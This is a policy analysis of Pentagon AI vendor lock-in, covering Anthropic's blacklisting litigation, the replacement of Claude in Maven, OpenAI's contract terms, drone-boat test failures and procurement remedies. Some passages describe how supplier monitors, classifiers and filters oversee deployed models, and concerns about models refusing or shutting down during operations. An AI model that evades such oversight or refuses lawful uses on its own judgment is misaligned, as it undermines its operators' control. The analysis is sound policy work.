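In California, Lin ruled that the 2010 law covers the risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage a system, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had also not given less drastic measures the consideration the law required. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for telling contractors to end all business with Anthropic. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes the injunction as a permanent bar on enforcing the measures.

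The D.C. Circuit gave Hegseth much more latitude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that he was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind.

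As of early December 2026, DOD can apparently keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. The California injunction protects Anthropic from the wider measures, such as the order to every federal agency, but it doesn't require DOD to buy anything. As of November 20, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch, which is some evidence but a small sample.

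### How hard the models were to replace

DOD probably missed its own 180-day deadline by a few weeks. On September 10, nine days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. He expected the rest to move by the end of the month, 209 days after the order. The delay is a poor measure of how difficult the move was, though, because Lin's March ruling had suspended part of the legal basis for the removal, and some offices may have felt less pressure to hurry.

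Michael didn't explain what the 90 percent measured. If it was users, the remaining tenth could still have relied on the systems that were hardest to change. He did say that all of the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Maven had new models by about July 10, roughly four months after the order.

Both figures are far below NAVSEA's 36-month estimate for leaving Microsoft's cloud. Even if that estimate was three times too high, leaving the cloud would have taken longer than replacing Claude.

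The removal also affected many organizations outside DOD. Trade associations told the California court that their members might have to re-engineer products they sold to the military. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its USAi platform and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Agencies can block a chatbot within hours, but that doesn't mean they had an equally good replacement ready.

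Retesting and security approval may have taken much of the time. Before each new Claude model went into use, DOD and outside cloud providers ran security tests and their own evaluations. If the replacements went through the same process, each needed new tests. DOD doesn't appear to have published the test results, how long the tests took, or what the whole change cost.

DOD also benefited from starting with companies it already knew. Anthropic's clearance had taken 18 months, three times as long as the planned phase-out. A supplier new to military work might have been unable to replace Claude in time, however good its model was.

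### Whether the change affected operations

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on October 11 that Anthropic's models had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that DOD now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster.

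Sankar and Michael both know the systems well, but neither is neutral. Sankar also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so the company benefits if the change looks painless. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo that justified its designation.

Toh and Mullins were more doubtful in late October. They thought it unclear whether DOD had found an adequate replacement, and cited media reports that the military was relying more on OpenAI (BBC) but still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems (Fortune and Reuters). However, the Fortune and Reuters reports date from March, when the phase-out had barely begun. They are good evidence that military users expected or met difficulties early on, but not that the difficulties continued into October.

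Sankar is therefore probably right that DOD had replaced the models, at least in the systems Palantir runs. His claim that this had no effect on operations is harder to accept without measurements. One official told Vincent that work done in 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. But the official blamed missing features in the government's software, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

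Users could easily miss a small change in accuracy. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That leaves the planner about 14 seconds per strike, though other people presumably review the plan. If the old model made mistakes in 1 percent of its summaries and the new one in 2 percent, 1,000 summaries would contain ten more mistakes, and the planner would have little time to notice them.

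To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, DOD would need to test each model on about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,313 cases.

DOD may have done this privately. If it did, publishing even a rough comparison would be much more persuasive than users' impressions.

### The model changed and the platform stayed

DOD replaced the language model in Maven but kept Palantir's platform, including its ontology, permissions and workflows. This supports the earlier point that switching costs can differ greatly between parts of one system. It is decent evidence that DOD can replace a language model within months when a platform already connects the model to the military's data, but almost no evidence of how long replacing the platform would take.

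The change may have strengthened Palantir's position. DOD can now choose among several models in Maven, so each model's developer has less leverage over DOD. But DOD makes that choice through Palantir's software, which becomes more useful as it offers more models. If Palantir refused a safety requirement, DOD couldn't replace it as easily as it can switch models.

Claude was also relatively easy to remove because users gave it instructions in ordinary language. A team that asks a model to summarize reports can give the same request to another model. Teams that had built agents around Claude's behavior would have had to check many more steps, and the military will probably build more such agents. The next replacement could therefore take longer, even with several models available.

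### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement within days, and its CEO, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed. The company has disclosed only parts of the agreement. Employees at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in an open letter, and some users began a boycott. Then, on March 2, Altman announced stronger wording on surveillance. OpenAI also said that DOD's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

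Eight days later, Tillipman published an analysis of these disclosed terms. She thinks the main difference from Anthropic's position is who gets to interpret the limits.

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits that refer to existing law and DOD policy |
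| Who interprets the limits | Reportedly Anthropic | Mainly DOD |
| Technical control after deployment | None for Claude Gov | Access, monitoring and automatic filters, according to OpenAI |

How DOD interprets the word "intentional" could matter a lot. If an analyst asked a model to find everyone who had met a foreign suspect, and the answer included detailed profiles of 300 Americans, DOD could say that the suspect was the target and the Americans were incidental. OpenAI might disagree, but probably only after the analyst had the profiles. Tillipman points out that the government would interpret the term first and the company could usually object only afterward.

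OpenAI's options in a dispute depend partly on which type of contract it signed, which it hasn't said. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier normally has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. An other transaction agreement (OTA) has whatever dispute process the two sides negotiated. If OpenAI's model reaches soldiers through another company's platform, some of the relevant terms may be in a private contract between the two companies. OpenAI could try to end its agreement, but this would also withdraw the model from acceptable uses, and the government might try to prevent it.

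Anthropic's limits would also have been hard to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual. Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitor couldn't block anything. Anthropic would probably have learned of a forbidden use only if someone reported it.

OpenAI says it kept much more technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, and the company controls access and monitoring through what it calls a safety stack. It can update the classifiers that detect forbidden requests, and employees with security clearances stay involved. Tillipman considers this potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal, because a filter can stop a forbidden use before it happens.

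If OpenAI's description is accurate, DOD expelled a company that could not interfere with its deployed models and accepted one that could. This is hard to reconcile with DOD's argument that suppliers could disable systems during operations. Perhaps DOD cared more about the principle that it, rather than the supplier, interprets the rules, or expected OpenAI never to block anything important. Altman told employees that they don't get to make operational decisions, and said the safety stack might annoy the government.

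Tillipman finds no clear answer to what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use, though Hegseth's strategy suggests that DOD would want the use to go ahead. Tillipman also notes that the General Services Administration has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies, which would bar AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of their suppliers' policies. She concludes more broadly that Congress and the courts should settle questions such as domestic surveillance. That seems right for limits that are supposed to last, since DOD and a supplier can rewrite a contract in a weekend, but a contract is still useful while Congress has not acted.

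### Limits on use and evidence that a system works

Removing a supplier's limits on use doesn't make its model more accurate, so DOD could have an "any lawful use" contract for a model that confuses buses with missile launchers. But testing could help settle some disputes about limits, including the one over autonomous weapons. Anthropic's doubts about these weapons rest largely on reliability, which DOD could examine by running Claude on thousands of cases it hasn't seen before. If Claude failed, DOD would have its own reason not to use it, whatever the contract allowed, and if it passed, Anthropic's argument would be weaker. Testing accuracy couldn't settle the dispute over surveillance, because a model that identifies people more accurately is also better at mass surveillance.

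According to Anthropic's head of public sector in the California case, evaluators gave each new Claude model prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its behavior with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations. The government relied on this account in its own arguments. DOD therefore got independent tests of models from a supplier on which it depended heavily, which is evidence that lock-in doesn't always lead suppliers to refuse such tests. The scores aren't public, so it is hard to know how demanding the tests were.

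The arrangement also let evaluators test a fixed model version and keep their test cases secret, because a deployed Claude model stayed the same until DOD approved a new one and Anthropic couldn't see DOD's prompts.

Both conditions may be harder to maintain with OpenAI's cloud service because the company monitors use and can update its classifiers after a test. DOD may have arranged for private test accounts and notice of updates, but the disclosed terms concern permitted uses and don't mention either.

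DOD had a strong reason to ask every supplier for more testing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT and Grok therefore doesn't make DOD's AI more predictable, unless DOD has unpublished evidence about those models. Testing also doesn't seem to have been Hegseth's priority, since his January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

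The second premise of the lock-in argument therefore looks doubtful in this case. DOD had enough alternatives to reject Anthropic's terms, and it used those alternatives to get broader permission to use AI. If Claude had been as hard to replace as NAVSEA's cloud, Anthropic's limits might well have lasted longer. If those limits made the military safer, then weaker lock-in reduced safety here, though someone who thinks the government should set such limits could reasonably disagree. The dispute was unusually hostile, so it may be a poor guide to how DOD bargains with suppliers over ordinary tests.

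The punishment could also make suppliers less candid. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that its product wasn't reliable enough for a particular use, which is the kind of information a safety requirement should produce. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the D.C. Circuit ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing DOD's demands. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but 38 people who work on AI at major companies raised a similar concern in the California case. A smaller supplier that knew its target detector failed in snow might now hesitate to volunteer that information, which strengthens DIU's case for protecting companies that disclose weaknesses.

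## Whether competition between suppliers raises safety standards

DOD was free enough to replace Claude, and it used that freedom mainly to get rid of limits the supplier had set. A buyer can therefore be able to demand safety without valuing it. Here, a buyer values safety if it will give up some money, speed or capability to get it.

### Four kinds of buyer

| | Buyer values safety | Buyer doesn't value safety |
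|---|---|---|
| Free to switch | Suppliers offer tests and guarantees to win the contract, at a price near their cost | Suppliers compete on price, speed and permissions, and may drop safeguards that get in the way |
| Locked in | The buyer gets the tests its supplier finds cheap, and pays extra for others or goes without | Safety depends on the supplier's own standards, which the buyer has little power to change |

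The usual argument against lock-in depends on the buyer valuing safety. Otherwise, lock-in may make no difference to safety standards, or may even protect those of a careful supplier.

The Army comes closest to the top left box when it excludes application vendors from Next Generation Command and Control on security grounds. NAVSEA may belong in the bottom left, though no public evidence shows that Microsoft refused it a test. The Anthropic dispute fits the top right fairly well, but people within DOD wanted different things, and its evaluators tested each new Claude model while its leaders were calling tests "blockers".

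### What suppliers compete on

Suppose the Army scores bids for software that finds vehicles in drone video. Each extra $1 million in price costs a bidder 2 points, and each percentage point of error costs it w points. One bidder could spend $3 million on extra testing and repairs, which would cut its error rate from 6 percent to 2 percent. If it adds the $3 million to its price, it loses 6 points on price and gains 4w points on accuracy. The work helps it win only if

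4w > 6, so w > 1.5.

If the Army sets w at 3, the careful bidder scores 6 points higher than its rivals, which then have to improve. It scores 6 points lower than a rival that skipped the work if the Army doesn't score errors. A company without rivals might do the work anyway, out of pride or fear for its reputation, but a company facing competition could lose the contract by doing it. DOD's insistence on "any lawful use" terms has a similar effect because it favors the supplier that asks for the fewest restrictions.

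The Army also has to measure errors well enough to reward the company with the more accurate model. If it tests two models on 100 images each, and their true error rates are 2 and 4 percent, the worse model has about a 27 percent chance of tying or winning. With 1,000 images each, the chance falls below 1 percent. A supplier that knows the result of a small test depends heavily on luck has less reason to spend money on accuracy.

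Competition can also reward claims that nobody has checked. *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, an essay in the newsletter Defense Tech Signals, accepts that failed tests are a normal part of development, but objects that a company can market its products as ready for battle to win contracts, then describe them as prototypes when they fail. The essay is about Anduril and relies partly on unnamed users, but the incentive would apply to any company whose customers buy before they test.

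### What several suppliers add

Testers can compare several suppliers' products on the same task. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes a DOD trial, completed in January 2025, in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for use in military medicine. If all three models invent drug doses, the problem is probably hard to solve, but if only one does, its developer should explain why.

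A second supplier also gives the military a replacement if the first one withdraws its model or goes bankrupt, or if that model has a serious fault. This works only if the second product is already approved and some users know how to work with it.

Several models might also check each other. Roger Entner, an industry analyst, suggested to ClearanceJobs that DOD could have a "Council of Models" that makes joint decisions. If three models each make mistakes in 2 percent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

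3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12 percent.

But models that learned from similar data will often fail on the same cases. Suppose three models all fail on the same hard 1 percent of cases, such as trucks in snow, and each also fails independently on 1 percent of the rest. Each model is then wrong about 2 percent of the time, and the majority is wrong about 1.03 percent of the time. Majority voting removes only about half the errors, and the models' agreement on the hard cases could make users more confident in a wrong answer.

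Each added model requires more testing, but how much more depends on what is being tested. Labeling test images is often the slow part, and evaluators can show the same fresh images to three models as easily as to one. Connections between products are much harder to test. The Army's command system has more than 40 applications. If any of three language models can work with any of 40 applications, there are 120 combinations, and each new model adds 40. If any two applications can exchange data, there are 780 pairs. Nobody will test every pair thoroughly, so the Army has to guess which ones are dangerous.

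### The drone-boat tests

The Navy's 2025 drone-boat tests are the best public example of faults between different suppliers' products. The boats came from BlackSea Technologies, and the autonomy software came from two competing companies, Anduril and L3Harris.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's software. The boats rejected their instructions and went idle, becoming a hazard to other vessels. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of a follow-up report in which four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

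Toh and Ayoub write that a stand-down, a pause to review safety, followed the exercise with Anduril's software. But the stand-down a Navy spokesperson confirmed in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* followed a different accident, on June 23. There may have been two stand-downs, or Toh and Ayoub may have combined two events.

The June boat was running L3Harris's software, according to an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). A support vessel was towing the boat out of the harbor when an operator on the dock accidentally unlocked its autonomy mode. The software had a rule to stay 80 meters from other objects, which would have prevented collisions in open water but made the boat try to get away from the vessel towing it. The boat capsized the vessel and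 threw the captain into the water, and another crew rescued him.

In July, a boat from a third company, Saronic, stalled during another test, and a BlackSea boat hit it and jumped over its deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both the June and July accidents, including poor communication between the boats' systems and the outside autonomy software.

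Anduril replied to the criticism in an essay, which Chomsky summarizes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company argued that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to find faults. It said it had fixed the software fault and that testing had then resumed. This is a good defense of testing, and it is much better for a fault to strand boats off California than in a war. But, at least in Chomsky's summary, Anduril doesn't answer the sailors' complaint about what its representatives told them.

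A single company making both the boat and its software might have avoided the May failure, but probably not the June accident, in which the boat lacked a physical safeguard against a mistaken command. Manson reports that the boats afterward got a physical button to block such commands and a clearer display of their mode. Time pressure may also have contributed, because the program was less than two months from a deadline to deliver thousands of drones.

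Competition seems to have helped DOD respond to the July crash. The Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused L3Harris's contract afterward, worth nearly $20 million, according to Reuters. This was easier because another company's software ran on the same boats. DOD didn't explain the pause, so it may not have been a penalty for the accident.

Rivals also have a reason to publicize each other's failures. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that established contractors "should try to knock us down a peg". If they are behind some of Anduril's bad publicity, they may exaggerate, but buyers still learn about problems that Anduril would have preferred to keep quiet. The threat of such publicity could lead companies to hide their mistakes, but Manson says the rival drone-boat companies began to share safety lessons after the June accident.

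### GenAI.mil after August 2026

GenAI.mil, DOD's chatbot portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials said other models would soon follow, but Gemini had no competition there until ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026. By then more than 1.7 million people had used the portal, according to MeriTalk, so nearly all had started with Gemini.

An unnamed official told reporters that DOD was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The portal probably prevents lock-in for simple requests, because an officer who dislikes Gemini's summary of a report can give the same report to Grok right away.

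Saved work is harder to move to another company's product. ChatGPT's military version lets users build custom assistants for repeated tasks, such as filling out travel forms, and keep months of files and conversations together. Grok offers lasting projects and reusable "playbooks". If an office had 50 such assistants and each took three hours to rebuild and check elsewhere, switching would take 150 hours, or about a month of one person's time. For 2,000 such offices, it would take 300,000 hours. DOD could reduce this work by storing instructions and files in a form that every model on the portal can use.

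Offering several models through one portal reduces DOD's dependence on each model's developer but can increase its dependence on whoever runs the portal, which becomes hard to leave once people keep their accounts and files there and are used to working in it. This matters less if DOD controls the portal's code and can freely add or remove models. If a contractor controls the code, it has a position like Palantir's in Maven, where the language model changed but the platform stayed.

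Little public information exists on how models are tested before admission. DOD announced that ChatGPT and Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, its highest authorization for systems that handle sensitive unclassified data. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Gemini has the same clearance. This authorization covers data protection, not the accuracy of a model's answers.

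DOD doesn't appear to have published results on how often the three models invent facts, refuse reasonable requests or make mistakes in military work, though it may have tested them privately. Such tests matter less for travel forms than for targeting, but the portal's users also work on planning and logistics, where an invented figure could do real damage. Any results will need frequent updating as new versions replace old ones. At the August launch, ChatGPT users had GPT-5.4 Terra, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work said GPT-5.6 Terra would arrive soon.

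GenAI.mil has the conditions for suppliers to compete on safety, but there is little sign so far that they do. DOD could give all three models the same monthly safety test and show users the scores. Without scores, users will probably choose the model that is fastest or most pleasant to use, and suppliers will compete on those qualities.

### Staying with one supplier

A long relationship with one supplier can allow deeper inspection. Suppose a testing team needs six months to learn how a company's system works and where it tends to fail. The team spends a quarter of its time learning if the military changes suppliers every two years, but only a twentieth if it changes every ten. A supplier may also show more to people it has worked with for years and trusts to keep its secrets.

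A long relationship with a supplier doesn't by itself give the government access. The Army still lacks the data rights it wanted from the Stryker's longtime manufacturer, while DOD got independent tests of Claude after working with its developer for a fairly short time.

The argument works only if the military keeps the same testers long enough to use what they learn, and if the contract gives them access to each new version as well as the first one. The military also needs a penalty it can impose without leaving the supplier, such as withholding payment. Someone outside the program should repeat some tests, because a team that has worked with a company for ten years may become too forgiving. The argument is also somewhat weaker for AI, since six months spent learning one model may be of little use when its replacement arrives.

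Responsibility is clearer with one supplier. After the June boat accident, L3Harris pointed out that the operator who made the mistake didn't work for it. But DOD can get much of this clarity while still buying from several companies if it pays one of them to take responsibility for the whole system. That company would charge for the risk and would then have its own reason to test the connections between the system's parts.

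### Minimum standards for every supplier

A mandatory minimum standard would apply whichever company won. In the scoring example, if every bidder had to do the $3 million of testing, none could gain 6 points by skipping it. A program office locked into one vendor also wouldn't have to bargain for the testing.

In *A policy gap is threatening the Pentagon's AI innovation pipeline*, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to make DOD set baseline safety and governance standards that AI companies must meet before they can win contracts. He also wants Congress to require a record of intended uses before the military starts to rely on a system. The essay gives no evidence that the standards would work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that DOD use standard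 safety thresholds in purchasing and run tests that it now often leaves to vendors.

DOD already has a minimum standard for security. OpenAI and xAI had to clear Impact Level 5 before joining GenAI.mil, even though both have plenty of other customers. This is fairly good evidence that large AI companies will accept a fixed requirement when it is a condition of entry. A standard for how models behave would be harder to write, because an error rate that is acceptable for travel forms would be far too high for targeting. DOD could instead standardize the procedure, such as an independent test on unseen cases before first use and after each major update, and let the passing score depend on the task.

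Civil aviation offers the best evidence on how such a standard works under commercial pressure. An airliner needs certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before US airlines can fly it. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots, and Boeing promised Southwest a $1 million discount on each plane if the MAX required it. Boeing understated the importance of a new flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two MAX crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killed 346 people.

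Competition for customers who wanted low training costs probably made the 737 MAX less safe, and the minimum standard failed to prevent this because the regulator relied on the supplier. But the FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months, even though airlines had few other suppliers of large jets and would have needed years to replace their fleets. The FAA could accept the grounding because it didn't have to fly the planes itself, whereas DOD would be enforcing the standard against products that its own forces were using.

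Medical device regulation offers another way to handle frequent updates. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many devices before companies can sell them to any hospital. Under a 2022 law, it can also approve a plan for future changes in advance, so a company can update an AI device within agreed limits without a new review each time. A similar rule might let the military accept monthly model updates without leaving them unchecked or repeating every test. But the agency clears most of the devices it reviews because they are similar enough to older ones, so a minimum standard can be fairly undemanding.

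Minimum standards can also reduce competition. A $2 million test would take about 0.2 percent of Palantir's yearly defense revenue but 20 percent of the revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million a year. If the startup dropped out, the military would have fewer alternatives and more lock-in. DOD could avoid much of this problem by paying for the tests itself.

A minimum standard would therefore make safety depend much less on leverage, but only for the tests it covers and only if officials enforce it. A supplier that has passed has no reason to do better unless the buyer also rewards better results. The standard would be hardest to enforce against a supplier that DOD can't replace. If Maven failed a required test during a war, DOD would almost certainly keep using it, and Hegseth's board could waive any standard that wasn't in statute. A law could let troops keep using a system that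 failed for a fixed period while DOD withheld part of the payment until the supplier passed.

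## Contract terms and public capacity that reduce dependence

A law that sets minimum standards covers only the tests that lawmakers thought of. For everything else, a program office depends on its contract, its alternatives and its own staff. Several measures can strengthen its position, though none of them is free. (A held-out test set consists of cases the supplier has never seen.)

| Measure | Switching cost or information gap it addresses | Who pays |
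|---|---|---|
| Data and model portability | Moving data and rebuilding connections | The military, through a higher price |
| Priced exit plan | Moving data, and running two systems at once | The military, mostly if it leaves |
| Independent tests on held-out data | Not knowing how often the system is wrong | The military labels the cases and usually pays for access |
| Notice before model updates | Not knowing whether old test results still apply | The supplier, which keeps the old version running |
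| Software escrow | Losing the system if the supplier fails or withdraws | Usually the military |
| Government purpose rights | Rebuilding software that the supplier wrote | The supplier, which loses exclusive control and may charge for it |
| Second qualified supplier | New security approvals and retraining | The military, which tests and approves two products |
| Government infrastructure and staff | Rebuilding connections, and relying on the supplier's expertise | The military, every year |

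### Portability and exit plans

Portability means the military can move its data, and sometimes its models, to another company's system in a usable form. Bright and colleagues recommend putting software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs, so that it runs on any company's cloud. For models, they recommend ONNX, an open file format that many companies' tools can read. DOD could then train a target detector with one company's tools and run it with another's.

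ONNX helps much less with a model like ChatGPT if the developer doesn't hand over the weights. Without them, DOD can take mostly its own material with it to a rival, such as instructions, documents, test cases and records of past mistakes, so the contract should name these.

Bright and colleagues also propose a clause giving the government unlimited rights in any model trained on government data, including the weights. The clause would suit a detector that a company builds for Maven from drone video. But a company that has spent billions of dollars on a general-purpose model would almost certainly refuse to give up its weights just because the Army had adjusted the model with a few thousand reports.

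Portability can easily fail because nobody tests it. A supplier might promise exports in an open format, and DOD might learn years later that the exports omit permissions and edit history. Bright and colleagues suggest practicing a move to another platform every quarter. That is probably too often for a system as large as Maven, but moving one application a year to a rival's platform would show DOD what the exports lack and roughly what a full move would cost.

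An exit plan sets the price of switching suppliers before the military needs to switch. For example, a contract might require the supplier to export all data and definitions, answer the new company's questions and keep the old system running for six months, for a fixed $8 million. According to GAO, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies in M-25-22, its April 2025 memo on buying AI, to work with vendors on rights and data after deciding not to extend a contract. A departing supplier has little reason to be generous, so the military should agree on the details while companies are still bidding.

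A supplier bound by an exit plan could still do the minimum and assign its least experienced engineers to the switch to a new system. The military could discourage this by holding back the last payment until the new system works. An exit plan also can't do much about retraining or new security approvals, which the old supplier doesn't control.

There is some evidence that contract terms work best when combined with technical choices. Bright and colleagues cite a survey of 114 cloud customers, which found that the most effective protection against lock-in was to combine contract terms with choosing vendors that use standard formats. Few of those customers are likely to have had to sustain wartime operations while switching vendors, so the military would probably find switching harder than they did.

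### When portability is worth its price

In the earlier worked example, the current software is worth 100 a year, a rival's is worth 95, and skipping a safety test has an expected cost of h. Switching costs 60, or 12 a year over five years, so the military gains by leaving only if h exceeds 17. Suppose it pays 3 a year for portability, which cuts the switching cost to 10, or 2 a year. Leaving now pays if

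95 − 2 − 3 > 100 − h − 3, so h > 7.

The 3 appears on both sides because the military pays it whether it stays or leaves.

Whether the lower threshold is worth 3 a year depends on how the supplier reacts. If the supplier will never accept the test, a military with portability can leave and get 90 after paying the 3. Without portability, it gets 100 − h by staying or 83 by leaving, so portability is worth buying only if h is above 10. When h is 8, a military that had bought portability would leave, but it would have done slightly better to save the money and stay without the test.

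If the supplier gives in once it believes the threat, the military keeps the better software, gets the test and ends up with 97. The gain is large when h is between 7 and 17, because the supplier would not have believed the threat before. When h is above 17, the military could already make a believable threat, so it loses 3 and gains nothing.

| Yearly cost of skipping the test (h) | Gain from portability if the supplier never gives in | Gain if the supplier gives in to a believable threat |
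|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | −3 |
| 8 | −2 | 5 |
| 12 | 2 | 9 |
| 20 | 7 | −3 |

The military has to buy portability before it knows whether there will be a dispute with the supplier. Suppose the only possible dispute is over a test with an h of 12. If that dispute happens, portability is worth 12 a year before subtracting the premium if the supplier gives in, and 5 if it doesn't. The premium is therefore worth paying if the chance of a dispute is above 25 percent in the first case, or 60 percent in the second. Those are high odds for a dispute over one test, but the military will make many demands of an important system's supplier over five years, including on price, and portability helps with all of them.

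If the military knows which test it wants, it should write the test into the contract. The test in this example costs the supplier 3 a year, and a supplier still competing for the work might charge little more than that. Portability is more useful for requirements that nobody can foresee. Paying for it is a waste of money for a chatbot that fills out travel forms, because switching suppliers is already cheap.

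An export tool is also nearly worthless if it works badly. If a neglected tool cuts the switching cost only to 40, or 8 a year, leaving is worth 95 − 8 − 3 = 84 to the military, just 1 more than leaving without the tool.

### Testing rights and notice of updates

A right to independent testing helps the program office find out what h is, which portability doesn't do. A small test also requires fairly few resources. Labeling the 149 cases it needs takes about 25 hours, and the supplier only has to provide an account and some computing.

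The right to test the system achieves little if nobody uses it or if a bad score has no consequences, as with the Army's headset surveys, which had no passing score. A better contract might let the military withhold a tenth of the yearly fee while the error rate on unseen cases stays above 2 percent. The contract also has to forbid the supplier from keeping the test cases or training on them.

The General Services Administration (GSA) is testing the reliability of several companies' models before it awards multiyear contracts for the USAi platform, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). This is a good time to test because a company whose model does badly can still fix it to win the work, and GSA can still choose another company.

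Notice of updates gives evaluators time to repeat a test before users get the new version. One person can label 149 new cases in two weeks. Testing separately in four kinds of weather would take about 100 hours of labeling, so the office would need a second person or more notice. Either option would fit within Hegseth's target of 30 days from public release if the testers are ready to start.

The contract should let the military keep the old version of a system when the new one fails, because notice of an update is only a warning. The supplier would then have to run two versions and would probably charge for the computing. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which a careless supplier could overuse. The contract should also define an update broadly, because a supplier can change a system's behavior by adjusting its filters or standing instructions without changing the model.

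### Escrow and government purpose rights

Escrow, in which an outside agent holds a copy of the software, protects the military against losing it altogether, a real possibility under OTAs that let either side withdraw. For an AI model, the copy should include the weights, the software that runs them, and instructions, and the supplier has to replace it after each update. The military also needs suitable computers on hand, which for a large model could cost far more than the agent's fee. An engineer should try once a year to start the system from the stored copy.

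The conditions for release are the hardest part to negotiate. If the agent releases the copy only in bankruptcy, it is useless to DOD when a solvent company ends the agreement over how the military uses its model. DOD would therefore want the copy whenever a supplier withdraws. But a company like Anthropic, which was willing to lose the military's business to keep two limits on use, would probably reject a term that let DOD run its model without those limits.

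Government purpose rights reduce the cost of rebuilding because they let DOD give the supplier's software to a rival that takes over the work. Suppliers may charge more in return or decide not to bid. The rights are of limited use if the rival can't understand the code, or if DOD never checks that it received all of it.

Data rights can matter even when an agency doesn't want to change suppliers. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they couldn't share their damage-assessment model's outputs with other federal and state agencies because they hadn't obtained the necessary data rights when they awarded the contract. A military program that made the same mistake might be unable to warn other services about a model's errors.

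### A second supplier

A second supplier is useful as a threat only if it could take over soon, which requires that security officials have already approved its product, some users know how it works, and it does some real work. In the worked example, giving the rival a tenth of the work would lose the military 0.5 a year, because the rival's software is slightly worse. Suppose duplicate tests and approvals cost another 2 a year. If keeping the second supplier ready cut the switching cost to 20, or 4 a year, the threshold would fall from 17 to 9 for a total of 2.5 a year, about as good a bargain as portability.

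The military can lose a volume discount by splitting work between two suppliers. It would also get much less for its money if both suppliers depended on the same third company, as the language models in Maven depend on Palantir.

The acquisition reforms that Hegseth announced on November 7, 2025, include a requirement for two qualified sources, which Bright and colleagues treat as mandatory. But as they quote it, the requirement applies to contractors. Palantir could perhaps meet it by offering several language models in Maven, and DOD would still have only one Maven platform.

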